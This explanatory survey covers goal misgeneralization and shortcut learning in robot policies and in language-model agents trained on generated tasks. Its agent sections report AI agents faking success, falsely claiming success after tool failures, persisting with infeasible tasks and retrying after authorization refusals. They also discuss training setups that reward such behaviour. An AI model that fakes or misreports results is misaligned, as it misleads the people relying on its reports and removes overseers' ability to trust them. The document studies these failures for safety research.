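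*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the benefit of physical randomization more clearly than its cost. A simulated drone had to balance an inverted pendulum. One policy trained with fixed physical parameters, and another trained with mass, inertia and motor response times that varied by up to 10 percent. Over 1,000 test episodes with varied parameters, the first policy earned an average reward of 440 and the second earned 643.

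Haridevan and colleagues infer that the second policy learned more conservatively from its lower reward during training (398 compared with 428). But they do not report how either drone moved, and the reward may have been lower simply because the varied training levels were harder. The comparison, which was run only in simulation, shows that randomization made the policy more capable under varied conditions, but not whether it made the policy move more cautiously. The energy measurements on Cassie are better evidence of caution.

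Designers can avoid part of the trade-off by measuring the robot before they randomize its simulator. Lee recommends identifying the important dynamics accurately and varying only what remains uncertain. Baik and Lee did this for their robot's arms. With the simulator's default settings, the real and simulated arms differed by an average of 83.4 mm when following the same commands. Calibration reduced the difference to 13.3 mm, and the generator then varied the strength of the joint controllers with a standard deviation of only 10 percent.

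An accurate measurement can become inaccurate as joints wear or floors get wet, and a policy trained on a narrow range gets little practice with such changes. A designer who narrows the range around a measurement is in effect assuming that conditions will stay within it after training.

### Navigation on unfamiliar maps

Layout generators can change a robot's behaviour as much as physical parameters do. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to reach a target using distance readings from a laser scanner. Their four generators produced open spaces with scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts assembled from tiles to resemble warehouses or caves, among other places. They trained one specialist policy on each generator and a fifth policy on all four. The table gives success rates on 1,000 new maps per generator, averaged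 over three training runs.

| Trained on | Open | Maze | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Maze | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The maze-trained policy did even worse on passages and tiles than in mazes, although mazes were the hardest maps for the other four policies. Training on the hardest maps therefore did not prepare the robot for all the others. The combined policy matched or nearly matched each specialist on that specialist's maps, so in this experiment training on varied maps barely reduced performance.

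In mazes, the policy trained in open spaces drove straight towards the target and hit a wall 96.7 percent of the time. This is better explained as a capability failure than as goal misgeneralization. The policy did act as if it had learned "head straight for the target" instead of "reach the target", and the reward encouraged this to some extent, since reducing the straight-line distance earned reward. But a crash ends the episode with a penalty and stops further progress, so an agent that competently pursued a smaller distance would avoid the wall and wait at the nearest reachable point.

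A later experiment supports this reading. Jestel and colleagues trained new policies on all four generators, now with a reward for progress along a planned route, so the robot no longer lost reward for necessary detours. The new reward alone did not help. Average success was 90.2 percent, compared with 91.5 percent under the old reward. When they also gave the policy the directions of the next few stretches of the route, success rose to 98.9 percent overall and from 70.3 to 98.8 percent in mazes. The robot had been failing because it could not tell from its scanner readings which way to go.

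In open spaces, the maze-trained policy sometimes drove past the target and circled it until time ran out. Jestel and colleagues attribute this to a speed that suited corridors. The policy was evidently pursuing the right goal, but the way it had learned to move in mazes caused a capability failure in open spaces.

### Robots that receive their goal as an input

The walking and navigation experiments produced no wrong goals, possibly because both gave the policy its goal as an input and varied that goal during training. Cassie's controller received a commanded speed and turning rate, each with a 1 in 300 chance of changing at every step. The wheeled robot received the direction and distance of a target that the generator placed somewhere new in each map. A policy that ignored these inputs would have lost reward constantly, so the training levels distinguished the intended goal from most alternatives.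 Moving the coin in CoinRun's training levels serves the same purpose.

Lee writes this kind of training as an average over goals $g$, in addition to the average over physical conditions:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[J(\pi;g)\right]$$

Here $p(g)$ is how often each goal appears in training and $J(\pi;g)$ is the expected return when the policy receives goal $g$. Lee recommends training on the whole range of goals the robot will need, including difficult ones, because a policy can fail abruptly on goals outside its training range. Cassie was trained on commands of at most 1.5 m/s, so we can't tell from its training what it would do if told to run at 3 m/s.

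A written instruction is also a goal given as an input, but it helps training distinguish the intended goal from others only if it varies independently of the scene. If the robot receives "put the bowl in the drawer" only in kitchens with a bowl and an open drawer in view, it can get a perfect training score by responding to the drawer instead of the instruction. Robots that learn from demonstrations do pick up such shortcuts.

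## Shortcuts in robot policies trained on demonstrations

Many robot policies now learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, and the plan for collecting them serves the same function as a procedural generator. The plan specifies which tasks to record, in which rooms, and from which camera positions. A room or camera position can therefore end up fixed or tied to one task, as a feature can in a maze generator. The demonstrations replace the reward function, and the intended goal is to carry out the written instruction.

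Developers often train general-purpose robot policies on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes from many separately recorded sub-datasets. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) took three policies trained on this collection and told them, in a simulator, to put a spoon on a towel, a task from the Bridge sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset, RT-1. Xing and colleagues' explanation is that the policies had linked the look of a scene to a task and so did not follow the instruction.

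The structure of the collection makes this easy. Of its 182,158 tasks, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset, and most sub-datasets contain fewer than ten tasks. Images from different sub-datasets also barely resemble one another, so a policy can often use the background to identify the sub-dataset and narrow down the task.

The same thing can happen within a sub-dataset. In one from Berkeley, people's activity changed the background during recording, and these changes coincided with switches between tasks. In another, Language Table, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy couldn't use it as a shortcut.

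### Measuring how much the camera reveals

Xing and colleagues divide what the robot observes into relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera's viewpoint. The correct action depends only on $u$. A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on $v$, which can happen when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data.

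They measure the dependence in bits. The entropy $H(u)$ is the uncertainty about $u$, so a factor with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the amount by which learning one factor reduces uncertainty about the other. Normalizing it gives a number that is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

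Now take two sub-datasets of equal weight that have no values of $u$ or $v$ in common, and suppose that $u$ and $v$ vary independently within each. Proposition 3.1 states that

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},\qquad C=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$$

where the subscripts refer to the two sub-datasets. The proof has three steps:

1. Knowing $u$ reveals which sub-dataset a recording came from, which is worth 1 bit. So $H(u)$ is the average of $H(u_1)$ and $H(u_2)$, plus 1. The same holds for $v$.
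2. Within a sub-dataset, $u$ and $v$ carry no information about each other. All they share is the identity of the sub-dataset, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit.
3. Substituting both results gives $2/(C/2+2)$, which equals $4/(C+4)$.

If each sub-dataset has one task and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the result is 1, because the viewpoint determines the task. If each has four tasks and four viewpoints, all equally common, $C$ is 8 and the result is one third. The viewpoint rules out half of the eight tasks, but the policy needs the instruction to choose among the other four.

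$I(u,v)$ stays at 1 bit whatever $C$ is, so more variety lowers the normalized figure without reducing the shared information. The figure can therefore mislead. If each sub-dataset has a single task recorded from 16 viewpoints, $C$ is again 8 and the result is again one third, yet the viewpoint still identifies the task completely. A safer measure is how uncertain the task remains once the viewpoint is known, which is 2 bits in the first case and 0 in the second.

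Proposition 3.2 covers sub-datasets that overlap. Let $K$ add up the share of each sub-dataset's $u$ and $v$ values that also occur in the other, so that it runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. Then

$$\bar I(u,v)\le\frac{4-K}{C+4-K}$$

This supports the sensible advice to record the same objects and viewpoints in several sub-datasets. But the proof assumes that the shared values are equally common in both, and the bound can fail when they aren't. Suppose one sub-dataset shows task 1 in 99 percent of episodes and the left camera in 99 percent, while the other shows task 2 and the right camera equally often. Every value occurs in both, so $K$ is 4 and the bound is 0, but the actual figure is about 0.86. Most of the correlation remains when each sub-dataset has only a few exceptions, much as "go right" remains almost optimal when only a few coins are at the left end of a corridor.

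### Breaking the link between camera and task

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. The robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the instruction described where the bowl started. Each sub-dataset paired its own set of starting positions with its own range of camera viewpoints, and the tests swapped these pairings. People watched videos of the tests and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did what the training data had paired with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the instructed task, even if it failed. The shortcut degree is the average score.

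Widening the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced the shortcut degree for all three models tested. Adding bowl positions helped the two models that received instructions but not the third, which received only images. The shortcut degree fell before success rose, so the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they could do the right one. Xing and colleagues chose the ranges to capture this transition, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

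They then fine-tuned $\pi_0$ (pi-zero), a vision-language-action model already trained on large robot datasets, to control a real arm. The model learned from 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all seen from the left camera, and 20 with a snack bag, all seen from the right. Both bags were always on the table. The tests again paired each task with the other camera.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success with cameras swapped |
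|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two objects, plus synthetic viewpoints | 0.15 | 0.55 |

An image model created the synthetic viewpoints by redrawing each picture as if the other camera had taken it. Each condition had only ten trials, so it is unclear whether the third object really works better than the synthetic viewpoints.

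The third object is still the more surprising remedy, because the new recordings never showed the tissue bag from the right or the snack bag from the left. A policy could have got a perfect training score by handling the third object when told to and otherwise choosing between the two bags by camera viewpoint. The trained policy followed the instruction instead, perhaps because one rule for all three objects is simpler to learn. As with the coin positions in CoinRun, the training data did not need to include every combination used in the tests.

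Digitally swapping objects between scenes also helped. In the original demonstrations, a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon on a bare table, each filmed by its own camera. Each demonstration included only one fruit, so the robot never had to choose between them. The swaps cut the shortcut degree from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, and from 1.0 to 0.68 in a related simulated test.

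A different training method can also weaken the link. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to predict features of the near future that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or lighting changes. In a swapped-viewpoint test on LIBERO, this raised success from 0 to 0.58 and lowered the shortcut degree from 0.73 to 0.05. As with domain randomization, the designer must decide which changes are irrelevant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation involving object layouts or the wording of instructions could survive.

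### When more viewpoints make things worse

In another LIBERO experiment, Xing and colleagues gave each task its own viewpoint, which increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on the swapped tests.

Varying the camera viewpoint helps only if the viewpoint is independent of the task. When ten tasks are split evenly between two viewpoints, the viewpoint carries 1 bit about the task, and the normalized mutual information is about 0.46. When every task has its own viewpoint, the viewpoint carries all 3.3 bits needed to identify the task, and the normalized mutual information is 1. Proposition 3.1 no longer applies, because the factors are not independent within each sub-dataset. Someone who counted the viewpoints and used the formula anyway would get 0.30 and wrongly conclude that the data had improved.

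A looser correlation can also harm a policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf, either vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. The training data had equal numbers of demonstrations of the two motions, but each motion occurred more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it should not have, and the upper book fell. Its success rate rose from 44 to 84 percent after the researchers identified the harmful demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

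### Repeating trained motions in changed scenes

LIBERO's standard test reuses the training tasks with tiny shifts in the objects' positions, so a policy can score well by repeating what it did in training. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. They told a policy to pick up a bottle of salad dressing after replacing the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, and it picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the policy fetched the salad dressing as before. Policies that scored above 90 percent on the standard test fell to almost zero in many of the tests that moved objects or changed the task.

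Fei, Wang and colleagues (*LIBERO-Plus*, 2025) found the same behavior when they changed the instruction to name another object in the scene. A policy told to fetch the butter still fetched the alphabet soup, as it had in that scene during training. They also measured the effects of seven kinds of change separately. For OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used model, success fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 percent when the camera was changed and to 37.2 percent when the arm started in a different pose. Rewording the instruction lowered success less, to 81.5 percent. But deleting the instruction had almost no effect on the tasks that involved fetching different objects, so tolerance of new wording is poor evidence that a policy understands language.

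Fei and colleagues then retrained a version of this model on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations. On their benchmark, success with changed cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent. The new data did not vary the arm's starting pose, and success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. This fits the principle in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) that more data reduces shortcuts only when it adds the relevant variation. Changing how a policy represents movement can also improve robustness. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reports 66.0 percent success with changed starting poses, using a policy that describes its movements relative to what it observes.

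These policies can follow instructions when the scene alone does not identify the task. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares groups of LIBERO tasks that differ in how much information the instruction adds to the scene. In one group, ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them. When the instruction was swapped for that of another task, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task 97 percent of the time. In another group, each task has its own arrangement of objects. After the same kind of swap, the model completed the new task at most 1 percent of the time and the scene's original task at least 97 percent of the time.

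The same work includes evidence that correlation alone does not explain shortcuts. The researchers painted a small square in the corner of every training image, with a different colour for each of ten tasks, so the square identified the task perfectly (a normalized mutual information of 1). The policy hardly used it. When the square and the instruction conflicted, the policy followed the instruction 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for a policy trained without squares. The proposed explanation is that the model could already use instructions before this training, so the square did nothing to reduce its errors. Whether a policy learns a shortcut therefore depends on what it can already do as well as on the correlation.

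### Shortcut or proxy goal?

The camera viewpoint is only a shortcut, because it affects which action the robot takes but is not something the robot tries to bring about. It is harder to tell whether the resulting behaviour amounts to a proxy goal, such as "do the task that belongs to this scene". By Shah and colleagues' definition, it does if the robot does the scene's task well in the new setting and is also capable of the task it was told to do.

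The clearest evidence that a robot can meet both conditions comes from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which gave policies new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. In one set of these tests, $\pi_{0.5}$, a successor to $\pi_0$, completed the instructed task 24.4 percent of the time and the scene's original task 56.9 percent of the time. Removing the object that the original task required raised success on the instructed tasks to 54.4 percent. So in many of its failures, the policy could probably have done what it was told but competently did something else. OpenVLA-OFT substituted the original task even more often, but it still succeeded only 14.4 percent of the time with the object removed, so its failures were due more to a lack of skill.

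The arm that closed on empty air could be said to have the goal of reaching that spot, but the case is weaker than for a mouse that heads for a corner. The mouse finds its way to the corner through mazes it has never met, while the arm may only be repeating a movement. The steep losses in overall success when the arm starts in a different pose also suggest repetition, although they don't show where the arm went. "Shortcut" is the better description without evidence that the arm can reach the spot by a new path.

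Instructions can serve as shortcuts too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six policies by asking for a different object in a familiar scene. Three went where the scene's original task would have taken them. The other three, including $\pi_{0.5}$ in most trials, went where the requested object had stood in training, although it was now somewhere else. For these policies, the word "butter" specifies a location more than an object to find.

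When Zhang and colleagues moved the requested object, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached it in 29 of 200 trials, by a strict count. It never reached the object when they blocked the route by which the instruction affects how the network processes the image. When they instead blocked the route by which the instruction directly affects the arm's movements, it reached the object 64 times. The policy is therefore drawn both to the object and to its address, the place where it used to be, like the mouse that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials, because the object was still at its address.

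## Task generators for language-model agents

Language-model agents also train on generated levels. Each level is a task with a written request, a small computer system to work in, and a program that checks the result. Language models now write all three, so a task can have fixed features that no settings file lists.

### From a request to a reward

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, describe a generator for agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. It makes each task in four stages:

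1. Write the request. A language model receives a randomly drawn category, such as log analysis, along with a difficulty and a scenario. It writes a request and a separate, hidden record of the exact file contents and expected results.
2. Build the computer. The model writes instructions for a container, an isolated environment that works like a small separate computer, and tests that check whether the necessary files are there. If these tests fail, it gets up to three rounds to fix the container.
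3. Write the final tests. These check the state of the container after the agent has finished. The pipeline confirms that they fail before the agent starts.
4. Filter. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model from 2025, attempts the task 16 times. The pipeline keeps the task if at least one attempt passes the final tests.

The filter discarded about half of the candidates and left 3,255 tasks. During training, an agent gets up to 16 turns per task and receives a reward of 1 if the final tests pass and 0 otherwise. Training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 10.7 to 53.3 percent on new tasks from the generator. On the human-written tasks of TerminalBench 2.0, its success rate rose only from 2.2 to 3.4 percent. Those tasks are also much harder, so the difference is not evidence that the agent learned the wrong goal.

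### What the filter holds fixed

If o3 passes a task's tests with probability $p$ on each attempt, the filter keeps the task with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

This is 97 percent for $p=0.2$, 56 percent for $p=0.05$, 15 percent for $p=0.01$ and zero for $p=0$. The filter therefore thins out difficult tasks and removes impossible ones completely. That is useful, because it also removes broken tasks. But together with the reward, it fixes several features, and each permits a proxy goal:

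| Fixed feature | Proxy goal that fits training | A task that would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can complete every task | Always deliver a finished result | Repair a file that no longer exists |
| Guessing what the user meant is enough to pass | Never ask a question | Delete "the old backup" when there are two |
| Only the final tests affect the reward | Leave the container in a state that passes the tests | Free up disk space without deleting files that someone still needs |

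These proxy goals are inferred from the pipeline's design. Gandhi and colleagues measured success rates but did not test which of these goals their agents learned. They acknowledge that their tasks resemble programming competitions more than the vague requests of real users, which may call for clarifying questions.

If some tests are too weak, the third row describes a misspecified reward instead of a misgeneralized goal. The filter can't always catch weak tests, because it checks whether o3 passed the tests, not whether it fulfilled the request. Suppose a task asks for the contents of a deleted log that nobody can recover, and the tests check only that a file with the right name isn't empty. If one of o3's 16 attempts invents a log, the task stays in the training set. Any impossible task that survives the filter therefore rewards faking success.

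Some generators deliberately keep a feature the same in every task. *TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) identifies skills that an agent lacks, such as retrieving the right customer record, and generates a separate environment for each skill. Every task in that environment requires the skill, so the agent gets no practice at recognizing when it is unnecessary. *TRACE* trains a separate add-on to the network for each skill and then trains a model to combine them, which may limit the problem.

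### Training with and without unanswerable questions

The most direct evidence on the first row of the table comes from models answering mathematics questions rather than from agents. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement learning to train four language models on competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. They varied the share of unanswerable problems from 0 to 50 percent. Another model, o3-mini, had created the unanswerable problems by altering ordinary ones, for example by deleting a number needed for the solution. Since the reward rule stayed the same, differences between the trained models come from the level distribution.

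When every training problem was answerable, all four models became less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30 percent of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. Replacing 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones made a large difference for three of the four models:

| Model | Refusals, all training problems answerable | Refusals, 10% unanswerable | Accuracy on school mathematics, all answerable → 10% unanswerable |
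|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% |

Making 1 percent of problems unanswerable had little effect on any model. This fits the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, since a model that answers everything loses at most 0.01 in average reward when 1 percent of problems are unanswerable, and up to 0.1 when 10 percent are. But the share needed to change behaviour varies. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 percent of levels was enough to change most behaviour, while the smallest model here needed 30 percent of problems to be unanswerable.

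Despite their low refusal rates, the two instruction-tuned models seem to have already had most of the skill needed to spot missing information, as the stricter definition of goal misgeneralization requires. They often reached high refusal rates within 50 training steps when at least 10 percent of the problems were unanswerable. The smallest model may have lacked that skill.

The results have two weaknesses. In a manual check, about 13 percent of the problems o3-mini had altered were not properly unanswerable, so the reward was sometimes wrong. Shi and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the 10 percent mix refused 99 percent of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it was trained only on mathematics. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But that set contained no answerable questions, and all their answerable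 tests were mathematical, so a model that refused nearly every factual question would have scored just as well.

### Agents that carry on with impossible tasks

An agent can do more damage than a model that answers a single question. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that if only success earns a reward, a safe fallback always has a lower expected reward than an action with any chance of success. For example, a command with a 1 percent chance of working and a 99 percent chance of corrupting a database has an expected reward of 0.01, while stopping earns 0. Their training method, GracefulRL, produced models that fell back selectively when acting would be unreliable and largely kept their ability to solve tasks.

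*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests two agents under conditions absent from their training, including unsolvable tasks. Both agents trained on the same kinds of map queries and calculations, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The paper reports that the reinforcement-learning agent was prone to "boundary blindness", a weakness in recognizing when it should refuse a task, and attributes this to a reward structure biased towards completion.

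They also tested whether agents relied on the names of tools, which had stayed the same throughout training. In one test, they kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. In another, they replaced all the meaningful names with random identifiers. The agent trained by imitation depended more on memorized names, while the one trained by reinforcement learning was better at using the descriptions. Relying on a memorized name is a shortcut, much like the robot policies' use of "butter" as a location.

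Other studies measure similar behaviour without tracing it to training. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continued with infeasible tasks, using two to five times as much text as stopping early would have. Open Qwen models persisted more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed and checked whether their final reports were truthful. False claims of success were much less common under a structured reporting policy, so the models could probably recognize the failure in at least some of the cases where they claimed success. Neither result shows that a solvability filter caused the behaviour, because the models differ in many other ways.

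### Varied tasks and varied cues

More variety does not necessarily separate the intended goal from a proxy. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 1,040 office tasks for about $80, using mock email, calendar and similar services. They used the tasks to test agents but also propose the generator for training. The generator varies the tasks in three ways. It shuffles the order of services in the prompt for the model that writes the tasks, rotates the type of action each task focuses on, and shows that model the last ten task names to avoid repeats.

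These controls change the required actions as well as the wording. Creating an event, for example, takes different actions from listing events. But none of the controls changes the correct response to a familiar cue. ClawEnvKit also rejects tasks that a language model judges infeasible, so solvability doesn't vary across tasks.

ClawEnvKit's services fail at random, with an error or a delay on 25 percent of calls. An agent gets credit for recovering from an error if it soon repeats the same action successfully. Because these failures are temporary, repeating a failed call is a good strategy throughout training, and an agent trained this way might keep repeating a call that a real service had permanently refused. Li and colleagues warn that agents may learn to exploit how predictable imitation services are. ClawEnvKit handles side effects better, because every task has at least one safety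 rule, such as a ban on deleting calendar events, and breaking it reduces the score to zero.

*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) describes a generator that specifies the correct solution before it builds the environment. One setting, obfuscation, removes details from the request, which makes the task harder without changing the correct answer. A question about the dropout rate of a particular group of students might become "Are we ready for the ACEN follow-up?", which refers to an accreditation review.

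Another setting adds distractors, such as outdated records, so that following a misleading cue can differ from pursuing the intended goal. In one task, a manager asks whether certain suppliers are meeting their target. The database contains a 90 percent target for on-time delivery and an 85 percent target for a different measure. An agent that takes the first target it finds may use the wrong one. The suppliers' rate is 81.25 percent, which misses both targets, so a yes-or-no answer would not reveal the mistake. AutoGym therefore also checks which target the agent used.

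AutoGym also includes tasks whose correct answer is "none", which penalizes agents that always find something to report. But every task must contain enough information to meet its criteria, so the agent never has to say that it cannot tell. Noronha and colleagues show that their settings control difficulty. With more complex tasks, vaguer requests and more distractors, the share of tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 10 to 39 percent. Noronha and colleagues did not test which goals agents learn from these tasks.

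Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* that there are well-established methods for checking whether environments are correct, but too little research on how to evaluate how diverse, complex and realistic they are.

### Domain randomization for tool use

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies domain randomization to agents that call software tools. It alters 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks in 22 ways, sorted into four groups. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell across the 21 models tested.

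| What changed | Example | Typical drop |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Typing errors or a reworded request | Under 5 |
| Available tools | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 |
| Information for choosing a tool | A tool with "Budget" in its name whose description lists a higher cost | About 40 |
| Results of calls | The first call returns an error | About 30 |

Larger models were not consistently more robust. The most common mistake in the third group was to trust a tool's name over its description.

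The team then retrained a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing about 4,000 clean training examples with altered ones from the first three groups. It scored 46.3 percent on altered tasks, compared with 40.4 percent for the same model trained on clean examples, and its accuracy on the original tasks barely changed. Misleading tool information lowered its accuracy by 33.1 points instead of 45.0, but extra tools lowered it by at least as much as before. As with the robots, varying the relevant feature helped most. Training on only the first two groups raised accuracy on tasks with misleading tool information from 18.8 to 23.0 percent, while a training set of the same size that included the third group raised it to 30.3 percent.

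Training did not include errors from tools, yet the drop they caused also shrank, from 31.5 to 23.1 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. Their published percentages imply roughly these outcomes in 1,194 trials where the first call returned an error:

| After the error, the agent | Trained on clean examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Made the correct call | 386 | 492 |
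| Made a wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| Made no call | 380 | 240 |

The altered training data made the agent give up less often. As a result, it succeeded more but also made slightly more wrong calls. The benchmark scores both a wrong call and no call as zero, although on a real system a wrong call could do much more harm.

The benchmark's fixed features may make persistence look better than it is in practice. Each task takes a single turn and has a correct call, and a correct retry always earns full credit, even after an error showing that the agent lacks authorization. An agent that stops and tells the user about such an error scores zero. The benchmark therefore cannot distinguish an agent that retries when it makes sense from one that never accepts a refusal. Tasks in which the refusal is final and stopping earns the reward would separate the two, much as the unanswerable problems did in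 mathematics.

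## Auditing a generator before training

A designer can look for fixed features before training any agent. The generator's code shows what it can vary, and a few thousand sampled levels show what it varies in practice. Such an audit could have revealed that CoinRun's coin is always at the far right before any agent learned to run there. It has five steps:

1. List every parameter of the generator as fixed, ranged or dependent on another parameter.
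2. Sample levels and measure which features coincide with the reward.
3. Write down candidate proxy goals.
4. Solve the sampled levels for each proxy goal, and record how often the best behaviour for the proxy also earns the intended reward.
5. Add or reweight levels so that training separates the intended goal from the proxies.

Steps 1 and 2 adapt existing practice in benchmark and game design, and step 5 follows experiments on goal misgeneralization. Researchers in those experiments also classified levels by whether a proxy would succeed in them, but they usually chose the proxy first and built the levels around it. Steps 3 and 4 instead start from an existing generator and work through a list of possible proxies. This extension of the earlier work has no track record yet.

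### Listing the parameters

Some generators make the first step easy. The generator by Goldie and colleagues already describes each machine-learning research task in a short configuration file. Some settings in the file depend on others. For example, a dataset that the agent uses during development cannot also appear in the final test.

However, a configuration file shows only what could vary. This generator can score a task on performance, energy use or speed, but Goldie and colleagues used only performance in their experiments, so the scoring rule was fixed in practice. An auditor should record the values that training will use as well as those the code allows.

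*A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) describes a generator whose fixed features are written as rules. In its example, a fire engine crosses a burning forest on a 4 by 4 grid. The rules keep the start in the top left, the goal in the bottom right and a water source on one particular square. The generator searches for varied forests, but "go to the bottom right" describes the agent's task in all of them. This would matter if someone later moved the goal, but it does no harm if the agent will only ever work in that forest, since the variants are meant to prepare it for one difficult layout.

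Procgen is harder to inspect. Users of the original version can choose a difficulty mode, a set of seeds and some visual options, but not, for example, the number of lanes in a road-crossing game. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) modifies the code to expose more than 200 parameters across the 16 games. One command returns the values used in each new episode and takes about a fifth as long as a single simulated step, so an auditor can log thousands of levels quickly.

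Even a long list of parameters can miss a constant written directly into the code, such as one that puts the coin at the end of the level, so an auditor should also read the code. This is practical for Procgen because the code specific to each game is often under 300 lines, according to the project's documentation, *Procgen Benchmark*.

Kirk and colleagues sort the variation in benchmarks into four kinds: states, dynamics, observations and reward functions. These categories can help an auditor notice gaps. A designer who has randomized the layout (part of the state) may have forgotten to vary friction (dynamics) or colours (observations).

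### Measuring what coincides with the reward

Game designers already have a standard method for examining what a generator produces, called expressive range analysis, from 2010. *Visualising Generative Spaces Using Convolutional Neural Network Embeddings* (2022) explains that the designer generates many levels, scores each one on measures such as difficulty, and plots them on two of the measures. Crowded areas of the plot show what the generator usually makes, and empty areas show what it rarely or never makes. *Level Generation with Constrained Expressive Range* (2025) describes a version called a corner plot, which shows the measures both separately and in pairs.

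An empty area can mean that two features depend on each other. *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) gives an example from *Super Mario Bros.* scenes, where some combinations of features never appeared for this reason.

Designers generally use these plots to judge variety and quality, so the measures usually describe the whole level. An auditor looking for proxy goals has to include a measure of the reward, such as the coin's position as a share of the level's length. In a plot of CoinRun levels, every point would then lie on one line at the far right, however much the terrain varied.

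For a feature that a maze square either has or lacks, such as a bright floor, the auditor can measure how often the cheese lies on a bright square and how often a bright square holds the cheese. If both figures are 100 percent, "go to the bright square" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same square in every maze. If the cheese is always on a bright square but each maze has ten of them, the second figure is 10 percent. Brightness then no longer identifies which square has the cheese, but it still narrows the mouse's search to ten squares.

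Checking features in pairs can miss a pattern that involves three. Suppose the cheese lies on the brightest square in small mazes and on the darkest in large ones. Across all mazes, brightness might seem unrelated to the cheese, even though brightness and maze size together determine its position. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) notes the same weakness in expressive range analysis, which usually relies on two-dimensional plots.

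### How many levels to sample

If a share $p$ of levels is distinguishing, the probability of finding none among $N$ independently sampled levels is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with finding none:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

An auditor who finds no distinguishing levels in a sample of 3,000 can say with 95 percent confidence that such levels make up less than about 0.1 percent of all levels. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would miss them all less than 5 percent of the time.

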